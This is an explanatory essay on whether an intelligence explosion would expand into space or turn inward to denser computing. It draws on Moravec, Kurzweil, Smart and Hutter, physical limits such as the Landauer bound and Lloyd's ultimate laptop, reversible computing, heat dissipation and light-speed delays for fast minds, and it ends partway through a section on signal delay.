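# Would an intelligence explosion expand into space or turn to denser computing?

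## The two pictures and the ideas needed to compare them

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because AI systems improve AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. A weak form of this loop already exists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies report their own systems speed up their research. Nobody yet knows whether the loop can sustain itself without more computers or more human researchers.

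Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ in strictness. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and finds that this may never happen if new ideas become harder to find. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A looser definition also includes capabilities that grow by many factors of ten and then level off, and this definition is the useful one for asking where the growth would go.

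More intelligence generally takes more computation, which a civilisation can get in two ways. Outward growth means controlling more matter, energy and volume, and using them to compute. It begins with more factories and power stations. If it continues, it leads off the Earth and towards the stars, and could in time remake the visible universe. Inward growth means getting more computation from the same matter and energy, through smaller, faster or more efficient computers. A civilisation that grew only inward could leave nearly all of the visible universe untouched.

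### The outward picture

In the roboticist Hans Moravec's version, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), organisations of robots spread through space and transform whatever they occupy. As they spread, less of their territory remains undeveloped, and competitors gain more by refining the matter they already hold than by claiming new matter. The inhabited part of the universe becomes one vast computer network. Moravec estimated that the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms could hold 10³⁰ cities, each with a million human-scale minds and their surroundings. This assumes that every 100 atoms store one useful bit and that a city takes 10²⁴ bits. Spreading to every star in the visible universe would multiply the number of cities by roughly 10²².

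The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the opposite order, with inward growth dominating first. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk from 2002, he distinguished "growing in", which uses finer and finer pieces of matter for computation, from "growing out", which uses more of the universe's material. He said both were under way, but mostly growing in, because Moore's law (the long trend by which chipmakers fit more and more transistors on a chip) works by shrinking parts. He expected inward growth to come in waves until it met a barrier somewhere below the scale of atoms, which would push expansion outward. Computation would then fill the solar system in the 22nd century and move on to the rest of the universe. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes this as the last stage of cosmic history, under the heading "The Universe Wakes Up". In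 *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), Kurzweil expected intelligence to spread as fast as information can flow.

So both Moravec and Kurzweil include inward growth. In Moravec's picture, machines expand outward while making computing denser in the territory they already hold. Kurzweil has them make computing denser first, then expand in earnest when further gains in density become hard.

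### The inward picture

The futurist John Smart goes much further. His 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis* proposes that a universal process of development leads every sufficiently advanced civilisation into "inner space", meaning ever denser, smaller and more efficient computing. The process would end in something like a black hole. Civilisations that stay in ordinary space would be rare developmental failures.

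Another argument for inward growth starts from the speed of thought. Moravec noticed that as minds speed up, a message between two fixed places takes longer by their own clocks, so the places seem to grow farther apart. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, light travels only 300 metres per subjective second, and a reply from the nearest star takes more than eight million subjective years. Some futurists conclude that every gain in speed makes distant expansion less attractive than building better computers at home. This conclusion depends on preferences as much as on physics, since a fast mind could choose to wait.

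### How each looks from outside and from inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguished the two kinds of growth by what stays fixed. In his inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers until it becomes computronium, the best computer that physics allows per unit of matter. In his outward explosion, a growing amount of matter is turned into computers of fixed efficiency.

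Hutter then asked what ordinary humans would see if they watched without taking part. During an inward explosion, they could for a while record the machine society and replay it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Later their instruments would be too slow, and they could measure only bulk statistical or thermal properties. Hutter likened this to watching a black hole from a safe distance. He supported the point with information theory, since an efficient society would compress its data and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise.

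In an outward explosion, onlookers would soon compete with the machines for resources and lose. They could then only flee, until the frontier moved too fast to outrun. Hutter calls the inward case interesting and the outward case a threat. This contrast holds only while the inward society uses no more matter than it started with. It might take more, because, as Hutter later discusses, competing agents that acquire more resources tend to spread.

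For the inhabitants of the machine society, the important factors are how much computing power they have and how they use any increase. If the supply is fixed, Hutter expects inventions, fashions and upheavals, but finds an intelligence explosion implausible even with better algorithms. If a larger supply speeds up minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power is used to run more inhabitants, no individual gets faster, though the larger society may invent more per year.

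Hutter does not ask in any of these cases whether the extra computing came from more matter or from better computers. Moravec's remark about distance suggests that the inhabitants could tell from how long their messages take. A society that has grown inward can stay close together, while members of a society spread over a solar system or a galaxy would wait minutes or millennia for each other's messages, and the wait would feel longer if everyone were sped up.

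Hutter thought in 2012 that technology was growing both outward, as computers became more numerous, and inward, as they became faster. He wrote that expansion usually follows the path of least resistance and that space is expensive. Inward growth would stop when matter had been turned into computronium, the most efficient computing material possible, and outward growth would stop when no accessible matter remained.

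### Power times efficiency

Hutter's two explosions correspond to the two factors of a simple product:

**operations per second = power in watts × operations per joule**

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so the joules cancel. Operations per joule is the computing efficiency. Outward growth raises the power and inward growth raises the efficiency. Because the two multiply, their continuous growth rates add. Writing C for operations per second, P for power and E for efficiency, with a dot for the rate of change,

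Ċ/C = Ṗ/P + Ė/E.

The same rule holds for the reciprocals of doubling times, a doubling time being how long a growing quantity takes to double.

A group of data centres that draws one gigawatt (10⁹ watts) and performs 10¹² operations per joule, both round numbers for illustration, performs 10²¹ operations per second. If its owners double the power every two years and the efficiency every three, then after six years the power has doubled three times, to eight gigawatts, and the efficiency has doubled twice. Total computation has risen 32-fold, which is five doublings in six years, or one every 1.2 years. The doubling time then lengthens to two years if efficiency reaches a physical limit, or to three years if power stops growing instead.

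Trends are easier to find in dollars than in joules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Multiplied together, these rates give growth by a factor of 3.75 a year, and higher spending accounts for about 70 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil judged in 2002 that growth was mostly inward, but if money is a fair proxy, recent growth has been mostly outward. Money is a rough proxy, because a chip can become cheaper without using less energy per operation, and a dollar of investment does not buy a fixed number of watts.

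The identity leaves out software. Better algorithms get more useful thought from the same number of operations, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that this gain is a further threefold or more a year. Ord describes models that add software as a third factor by counting AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Researchers disagree about how far software gains could go without more hardware. Hutter thought an explosion on fixed computing power implausible, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give roughly even odds that AI-driven software research would produce accelerating progress without more hardware. If it did, an explosion could begin before either kind of hardware growth had gone far, and systems already much more capable than today's would choose between the two.

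The identity also leaves out size. Engineers can shrink a computer without making it do more operations per joule. The identity then shows no gain, but signals cross the machine faster and its parts can work together more closely. Inward growth therefore includes both efficiency and density, and one can improve without the other.

### Three separate questions

Writers who disagree about outward and inward growth are often answering different questions: which comes first, what the end state looks like, and what a distant observer would see.

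| | Which comes first | End state | What a distant observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Outward, with refinement behind the frontier | Dense computing throughout the inhabited universe | He does not say |
| Kurzweil | Mostly inward, until it meets a barrier | A universe full of intelligence | Regions that older civilisations have transformed |
| Smart | Inward | Something like a black hole | Brief early signals, then silence |

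Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Inward growth could come first merely because designing a better chip takes less time than building industry in space, yet still contribute a small share of the final total. A dense end state can also be enormous, as Moravec's universe is. A civilisation that expanded late would look, for most of its early history, like one that never expanded.

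### Light speed and the shape of expansion

No known signal or spacecraft can travel faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres per second. Signal delay is the time light takes to cross a computer, a planet or a civilisation. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun, a little over four years to reach it from the nearest other star, and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

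The limit also prevents outward growth from staying exponential. Factories that build factories can multiply exponentially while there is unused material nearby. Once a civilisation has to travel for its material, the volume within its reach grows at most as the cube of the time since departure, and each doubling of that volume takes about 26 percent of the time already elapsed. After 1,000 years of expansion at nearly light speed, the next doubling takes about 260 years, and after 100,000 years it takes about 26,000. Because the doubling time keeps lengthening, any steady exponential gain in efficiency would overtake outward growth if it lasted long enough.

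Kurzweil accepted that, on current understanding, nothing can travel faster than light, but he hoped for shortcuts such as wormholes. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he estimated that computing capacity growing a thousandfold per decade would increase by a factor of 10⁹⁰ in 300 years, enough to fill the universe if light speed were no obstacle. He called the possibility of getting around that limit a conjecture, and no experiment supports it. Without shortcuts, expansion could reach at most 300 light-years in that time, a tiny part of one galaxy.

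### Heat and what a distant observer could detect

Nearly all the energy that a computer uses ends up as heat. On Earth, air and water carry it away. In space a surface has to radiate it, and the heat radiated per square metre rises with the fourth power of temperature:

**watts per square metre = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴**

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, and the formula assumes a perfectly black surface. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, each square metre radiates about 460 watts, so a one-gigawatt computer needs a little over two square kilometres of radiator. At 600 kelvin it needs a sixteenth of that area. Packing a computer into a smaller volume leaves less surface to radiate from. If a spherical computer shrinks to half its diameter and draws the same power, it has a quarter of the surface and must run about 40 percent hotter.

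The same law applies to planets. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. The Earth absorbs about 70 percent of incoming sunlight and radiates it back to space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. Adding power equal to 50 percent of incoming sunlight raises the heat it must radiate by a factor of 1.7. Its temperature rises by the fourth root of that factor, about 1.14, to about 292 kelvin, an increase of 37 degrees. Heat therefore limits how far power use on the ground can grow, but gains in efficiency add no heat.

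This makes a civilisation's power use easier for a distant astronomer to detect than its efficiency. A civilisation in a steady state gives off heat at the same rate as it uses energy, so if it got a million times more thinking out of the same power, its heat output would not change.

The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations only by how much power they use. In the version now common, a Type I civilisation uses as much power as all the sunlight reaching its planet, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts for the Earth. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun, and Type III that of its galaxy, around 10³⁷ watts. Humanity uses roughly 0.01 percent of Type I power, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, so its power use would have to double about 13 times to reach Type I and another 31 times to reach Type II. The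 scale registers only outward growth, so a civilisation on Smart's path could do an immense amount of computation and still rank low.

Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* describes the Fermi paradox as the mismatch between high estimates of the probability of extraterrestrial intelligence and the lack of any evidence for it. The outward picture makes the mismatch harder to explain. In his Edge talk, Kurzweil argues that civilisations older than ours would be ahead by millions or billions of years, and that it takes only a few centuries to get from mechanical calculators to filling the neighbourhood with intelligence, so we should see their work. He grants that one civilisation might decide to hide, but thinks it unlikely that millions all would, and concludes that humanity is probably in the lead. Smart instead offers the inward turn as part of the explanation. The lack of evidence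 alone cannot show which of them is right, because an empty galaxy and a galaxy of small, efficient civilisations could look much the same from here.

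## How much computation physics allows in a given mass

Inward growth can raise a computer's efficiency, measured in operations per joule, and its speed, measured in operations per second per kilogram. Physics limits both. The limit on efficiency applies only to computers that erase information, as nearly all of today's do. Every computer is subject to the limit on speed, but almost any design would overheat long before reaching it.

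### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing information releases at least a minimum amount of heat. Suppose a bit is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 in either case, so two possible states become one. The microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the information about the old value must go somewhere. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd explains that it can go into another bit, in which case the computer has only moved it, or into the random motion of molecules, which raises entropy.

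The size of the rise follows from the definition of entropy. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes an amount of heat

**minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2**

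The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, but cooling a computer on a warm planet saves no energy overall. At 4.2 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid helium, erasing a bit takes 71 times less energy than at 300 kelvin. But even a perfect refrigerator uses about 70 joules of work to pump each joule of heat back up to room temperature, which cancels the saving exactly. The total falls only if the surroundings are colder, which is why some writers suggest computing later, when the universe has cooled.

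Laboratory devices already come near the limit. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a bit made from a tiny whirlpool of current that can sit in either of two places in a niobium film. They pushed it back and forth with an alternating current, tracked it with a magnetic microscope and calculated the work per cycle. A steady alternating push cannot erase the bit, so they simulated erasure and found that the energy required was within a factor of ten of the limit at 4.2 kelvin. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, puts it at about five times the limit and adds that refrigeration removes much of the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. The total energy would be about five times the room-temperature limit with a perfect refrigerator, and more with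 a real one.

### Counting the doublings that remain

To compare a chip with the Landauer limit, one has to know how many bits it erases in each arithmetic operation. Call this number n, and let E be the chip's present operations per joule. Then

**doublings left = log₂ [ 1 / (n × E × kT ln 2) ]**

NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site filled with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which were entering full production in 2026, at 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin is 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule. This is about 25,000 times the site's efficiency, which leaves room for 14.6 doublings. If each operation erases 10,000 bits, 11.3 doublings remain. A chip that performs 10¹² operations per joule, roughly the level of a few years ago, has 15 to 18 doublings left on the same assumptions.

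| Bits erased per operation | Limit at 300 K (operations per joule) | Doublings left from 1.4 × 10¹³ | Doublings left from 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 21 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 11 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | 8 |

The smallest value of n, 10, comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). An operation on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it must lose about 8 bits, and Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The largest, a million erasures per operation, comes from a reader's comment on *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*. The reader calculated it from the claim that computers were only about a factor of 1,000 from the limit, and questioned whether it could be right.

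Real circuits erase far more bits than the arithmetic requires, because an ordinary logic gate overwrites its old output whenever it switches. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors and a 4-bit one about 300, and control circuits add more. A value of n in the thousands is therefore reasonable for 16-bit arithmetic and somewhat high for 4-bit. Better design could lower n, and each tenfold reduction adds 3.3 doublings.

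The shift to shorter numbers also makes recent progress look greater than it is. The Rubin site performs only 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, while Ho and colleagues give 1.4 × 10¹² for NVIDIA's older H100, though their figure covers only the chip and the Rubin figure includes the rest of the site. Chipmakers can't shorten numbers for much longer, since two more halvings would take them from 4 bits to 1.

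Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips, the type most used for AI. At that pace, 11 to 15 doublings would take 30 to 40 years. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) put the limit 15 to 60 years away, but assumed a doubling every 1.57 years, the average since 1946. Progress had already slowed to a doubling every 2.7 years after 2000, according to figures cited by Ho and colleagues. AI systems that design chips might speed progress up again and so reach the limit sooner.

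### Where conventional chips would stop

CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors, would probably stop improving before it reached the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated its ceiling by adding up the energy lost in transistors and wires. A transistor needs an energy barrier well above kT ln 2, or heat would flip it at random, so they assumed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They also assumed 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation. The low figure is for a bare multiplier in which a tenth of the transistors switch at a time, and the high figure allows for control circuits.

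Wires may matter more than transistors for energy efficiency. A chip has to charge each wire to send a signal along it, and industry figures show that the charge needed per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007. Shorter wires and lower voltages would help, but at very low voltages a transistor's on and off states are hard to tell apart. Ho and colleagues sampled all these quantities across their plausible ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the H100 after adjusting for the bit length of the numbers. Their summary for the research group Epoch gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

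Starting from the Rubin figure, the central estimate leaves room for about a 340-fold improvement, or a little over eight doublings. Each operation would then still use as much energy as 74,000 erasures at the Landauer limit. Forethought adopts the same 200-fold estimate for the current paradigm, but expects about a million-fold improvement if some later technology approaches the Landauer limit. The two figures are compatible because Ho and colleagues exclude optical wiring, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might exceed the CMOS limit.

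Chip manufacturing still has room to improve. IBM presented a process below one nanometre in June 2026. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it packs transistors nearly twice as densely as IBM's 2021 process and uses energy up to 70 percent more efficiently. That efficiency gain is at most about three-quarters of a doubling in five years. The rest of the gain in AI chips has to come from their design and the arithmetic they use.

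### How reversible computing avoids the limit

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, but a computer does not have to erase. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows its output also knows its input. Because it loses no information, the limit sets no minimum on the energy it uses. An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible input pairs give the output 0.

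The Toffoli gate performs AND without losing information. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the starting values. Lloyd shows that Toffoli gates can be combined to perform every logical operation.

Such a computer soon fills up with leftover bits, and wiping them would bring the Landauer cost back. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to clear them without erasing anything, which Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares to a hiker who retraces every step:

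1. Run the computation forwards with reversible gates and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards, which returns all the intermediate bits to their starting values.

After adding 3 and 5 in this way, the computer holds 3, 5 and 8, and its working memory is blank again.

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers the electrical energy that represents the bits. An ordinary circuit connects a wire of capacitance C abruptly to a supply at voltage V and loses ½CV² as heat, however good the wire is. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the current is about CV/t, and a resistance R turns this much energy into heat:

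**heat per switch ≈ (RC / t) × CV²**

Taking ten times as long to perform an operation cuts the heat it produces tenfold. In this method, called adiabatic switching, the power supply recovers most of the energy and reuses it for the next operation.

*RENESIS* (2026), a paper on design software for such circuits, explains why they also need reversible logic. The charge can return only along a conducting path, and that path exists only if the circuit un-computes its state. A gate that discards a bit loses the whole switching energy, which in today's chips is at least tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit.

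### What reversibility costs

Reversible computers are more efficient when they run more slowly. Heat per operation falls in proportion to the clock rate, so heat per second falls with its square. Hannah Earley, a cofounder of the London company Vaire Computing, told the science outlet FirstPrinciples that halving the clock rate cuts energy use fourfold. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed with half the power. By the same scaling, a thousand times as many gates, each running a thousand times slower, do the same work with a thousandth of the power. In ordinary transistors, leakage current would limit this saving at some point, because it flows for as long as an operation lasts.

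Reversible computing gains energy efficiency by using more matter. If N gates share a power P, their combined speed is proportional to √(N × P). A civilisation with a fixed power supply would therefore need four times as much hardware to double its computation. This would double its operations per joule but halve its operations per kilogram.

Reversible computing also needs extra memory, because intermediate results take up space until the backward run clears them. That run roughly doubles the number of steps. A designer can clear the results in stages, which saves memory but repeats more of the work. New information from outside is harder to deal with, because the computer did not produce it and so cannot clear it by running its own steps backward. A mind that keeps observing the world must eventually find more memory or spend energy to erase old observations.

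Errors keep the minimum energy of computation above zero. When noise flips a bit, the computer has to find the error and dispose of the information about it. Lloyd puts the energy this takes at kT ln 2 for each erroneous bit. If one elementary operation in 10¹⁵ went wrong and each arithmetic operation took 1,000 elementary ones, the minimum at 300 kelvin would be about 3 × 10⁻³³ joules per arithmetic operation, some 64 doublings of energy efficiency beyond the Rubin chips.

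### What engineers have built

Working reversible chips exist, but their savings are still small. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip close to commercial complexity. DeBenedictis mainly blames the inductor, the coil that holds the recovered energy between operations. About as much power flows through a reversible chip as through the ordinary chip it replaces, so an inefficient coil wastes much of the energy the logic saves.

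As a remedy, DeBenedictis proposes a superconducting strip that stores energy in the motion of its charge carriers and takes up less room than a coil. By this analysis, one layer of such strips could supply a reversible version of Horse Ridge, a chip for controlling quantum computers that gives off at most 165 milliwatts at 4 kelvin. NVIDIA's B200, an AI chip that draws about a kilowatt, would need hundreds of layers.

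Vaire's test chip, Ice River, has its energy-recycling power supply on board. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test the chip drew about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder, which is consistent with the 30 percent figure and equals half a doubling. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had put more effort into the power supply and kept the logic to simple circuits such as adders. DeBenedictis, who does not work for Vaire, told Science News that the company was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

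### The speed limit for a kilogram

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any computer can run, even a perfectly reversible one. To perform an operation, a computer has to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that a system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least h/(4E) to do this, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

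*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short version of the proof. Let pₙ be the probability that the system has energy Eₙ, and write ħ for h/2π. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is S = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ), and the two states are fully distinguishable when S is zero. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the energies gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

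When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts both vanish, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1. Hence t ≥ πħ/2E, which equals h/4E. Turned round, this gives

**maximum operations per second = 4E / h**

Lloyd applied the bound to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the ultimate laptop. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total, because each gate slows down in proportion. Existing electronics is far slower than this limit, partly because nearly all of its energy is in the mass of its particles and can't be used for computing. Another reason is that each logic gate moves millions of electrons, as *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out.

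Lloyd's figure depends on more than energy. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described quantum systems whose clock speed can become arbitrarily large compared with their energy, and concluded that a real speed limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. Those assumptions are plausible for a one-litre machine, but the number is less certain than its two significant figures suggest. Gravity may also lower it. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds at least a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's.

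### Why the ultimate laptop is a plasma

A system's maximum entropy limits its memory, just as its energy limits its speed. A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits, which is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd calculated that maximum for a kilogram in a litre by treating the whole mass as energy spread over the possible modes of radiation in that volume. The radiation would have a temperature of about 600 million kelvin and could hold 2 × 10³¹ bits.

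A computer that used all its energy and all its memory would no longer be made of atoms. Energy cannot drive logic gates while it remains mass, and releasing it would turn the computer into something close to a billion-degree plasma. Lloyd compared this to a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to contain such a plasma in a litre, let alone program it.

Lloyd also estimated how fast ordinary matter could compute. A kilogram holds about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons drove 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This is the more useful limit because the computer stays solid. Getting data in and out would still be slow, since reading and rewriting 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years.

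### Black holes as computers

Squeezing the laptop brings its parts closer together. The densest case is a black hole, which for one kilogram has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. It reaches the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, on the information that a region of radius R and energy E can hold:

**maximum bits = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)**

The one-kilogram black hole could store 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, far fewer than the plasma, because its radius is so small. Its speed limit is the same 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, since it has the same energy. A signal travels around the black hole in about the time one bit takes to flip, whereas a bit in the litre of plasma can flip about 10¹⁰ times while a signal crosses it, so distant parts of the plasma have to work separately.

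A black hole can compute only if the information that falls in comes out again in the radiation it emits as it evaporates. Lloyd noted that some work in string theory supported the idea that it does, but that a full answer needs a theory of quantum gravity. A one-kilogram hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most about 10³² operations. Larger holes last longer, and some writers see them as a civilisation's eventual destination.

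### Why heat limits density

A computer makes heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. Doubling the width of a cube gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so each square centimetre of surface has to carry twice as much heat. A stack of a hundred chips, each one centimetre square, a tenth of a millimetre thick and drawing 100 watts, would form a cube that gives off 10 kilowatts through six square centimetres, or about 1,700 watts per square centimetre.

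Coolant flowing through the cube raises the limit but does not remove it, because the channels take up space that could hold circuits and the coolant has to enter and leave through the surface. Water that flows in at 10 metres per second and warms by 50 degrees carries away about 200,000 watts for each square centimetre of inlet. That would be ample for the small cube, but a large enough one would still overheat.

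If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy, computing speed can grow only in proportion to surface area. A reversible computer's speed can grow faster, because its gates use less energy per operation when they run more slowly. Its speed is proportional to √(N × P), where the number of gates N grows with volume and the power P grows with surface area. Speed therefore rises as the width to the power 2.5. Doubling the width multiplies the speed by 5.7, compared with 4 for an ordinary computer and 8 if heat did not matter. Each gate in the larger reversible computer runs about 30 percent slower.

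Heat prevents any computer that erases many bits from reaching Lloyd's limits. A kilogram of ordinary matter performing 10⁴⁰ operations per second at 300 kelvin, and erasing one bit per operation, would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The ultimate laptop is much hotter and so radiates much faster, but Lloyd found that its error rate still could not exceed one in 10¹⁰ operations. Removing errors even at that rate would put 4 × 10²⁶ watts through a one-litre box, about the output of the Sun.

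### Whether inward growth has to end

Some futurists who expect inward growth to dominate argue that there is no real minimum to the energy computation requires. Current physics supports them for a single reversible operation. With enough time, memory and protection from errors, a computer running on a few watts could perform any number of operations. But a fixed amount of matter cannot keep doubling its computing speed, because its energy, its memory and the heat it can shed are all finite.

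Exponential growth reaches any finite limit after a finite number of doublings. NVIDIA lists a single Rubin chip at 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second. If the chip weighs about a kilogram with its packaging, and each operation counts as 1,000 elementary ones, it is 68 doublings below Lloyd's ceiling for ordinary matter and 104 below the ultimate laptop. If performance per kilogram doubled every 2.7 years, chips would reach the first limit in about 180 years and the second in about 280. If it doubled every month, they would reach them in about six and nine years.

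Lloyd's limits also apply to quantum computers, because he derived them for quantum systems. Describing the state of 300 quantum bits can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe, but measuring those quantum bits yields only 300 ordinary bits. Quantum computers solve some problems in far fewer steps, but this is an improvement in software and does not raise Lloyd's limits.

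Unknown physics might raise the bounds, but it could also make gathering matter more worthwhile. Even in Lloyd's formulas, combining black holes increases their total memory. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, so one large hole holds ten times as much as ten small ones with the same total mass. Growth could also stall long before any final bound. If conventional chips reach their ceiling in about eight doublings and reversible chips are not ready, a civilisation that wants more operations per second will have to find more power.

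## Signal delay and the size of a fast mind

More power and matter would allow a larger computer, but a larger computer is not automatically a larger mind, because its parts have to wait for each other's signals. The argument that this delay would turn fast minds inward has four steps:

1. Electronic minds could think a million or even a billion times faster than people.
2. To such a mind, light seems slower by the same factor.
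3. Distant parts of the mind then wait so long for each other's signals that they can no longer act together.
4. Complexity therefore grows inward, into smaller and denser machines, and outer space loses its appeal.

The first three steps describe a real limit on a single mind. The fourth step depends on further assumptions about what fast minds want and whether they have to act as a single mind.

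### How slow light would seem

In AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an extract from a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. A digital mind would not gain the full speedup, because reproducing one firing of a neuron may take many processor steps. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a thousand sequential steps for each firing and still estimates that minds on 2025 hardware would run 10,000 times faster than people. It adds that physics may permit factors of millions or billions. These ratios compare only the speed of the parts, and running a whole mind at that rate would also require enough processors and power.

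Each reply time in the table is for a round trip at light speed, as the fast mind would experience it.

| Speed-up | Light travels per subjective second | Reply from the far side of the Earth | Reply from the Moon | Reply from the nearest star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 km | 0.13 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 8.5 years |
| 1,000 | 300 km | 2 minutes | 43 minutes | 8,500 years |
| 1 million | 300 m | 1.5 days | 30 days | 8.5 million years |
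| 1 billion | 30 cm | 4 years | 81 years | 8.5 billion years |

Some published figures for signal delay are wrong. In one version of the argument, light travels three metres per subjective second at a billionfold speed-up, and three centimetres per cycle of a 100-gigahertz processor. Both distances are ten times too long; the correct ones are 30 centimetres and three millimetres. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, a parallel argument by Keith Henson, an early campaigner for space settlements, errs the other way by overstating the delay. It gives 2,169 subjective years for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit at a millionfold speed-up, but the correct figure is about 63. The argument still holds after these corrections, and the first one strengthens it.

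### The trade-off between speed and size

A mind can act as a whole only if signals cross it within the time it is able to wait. Its greatest width is therefore

**span = speed of light × tolerated delay ÷ speed-up**

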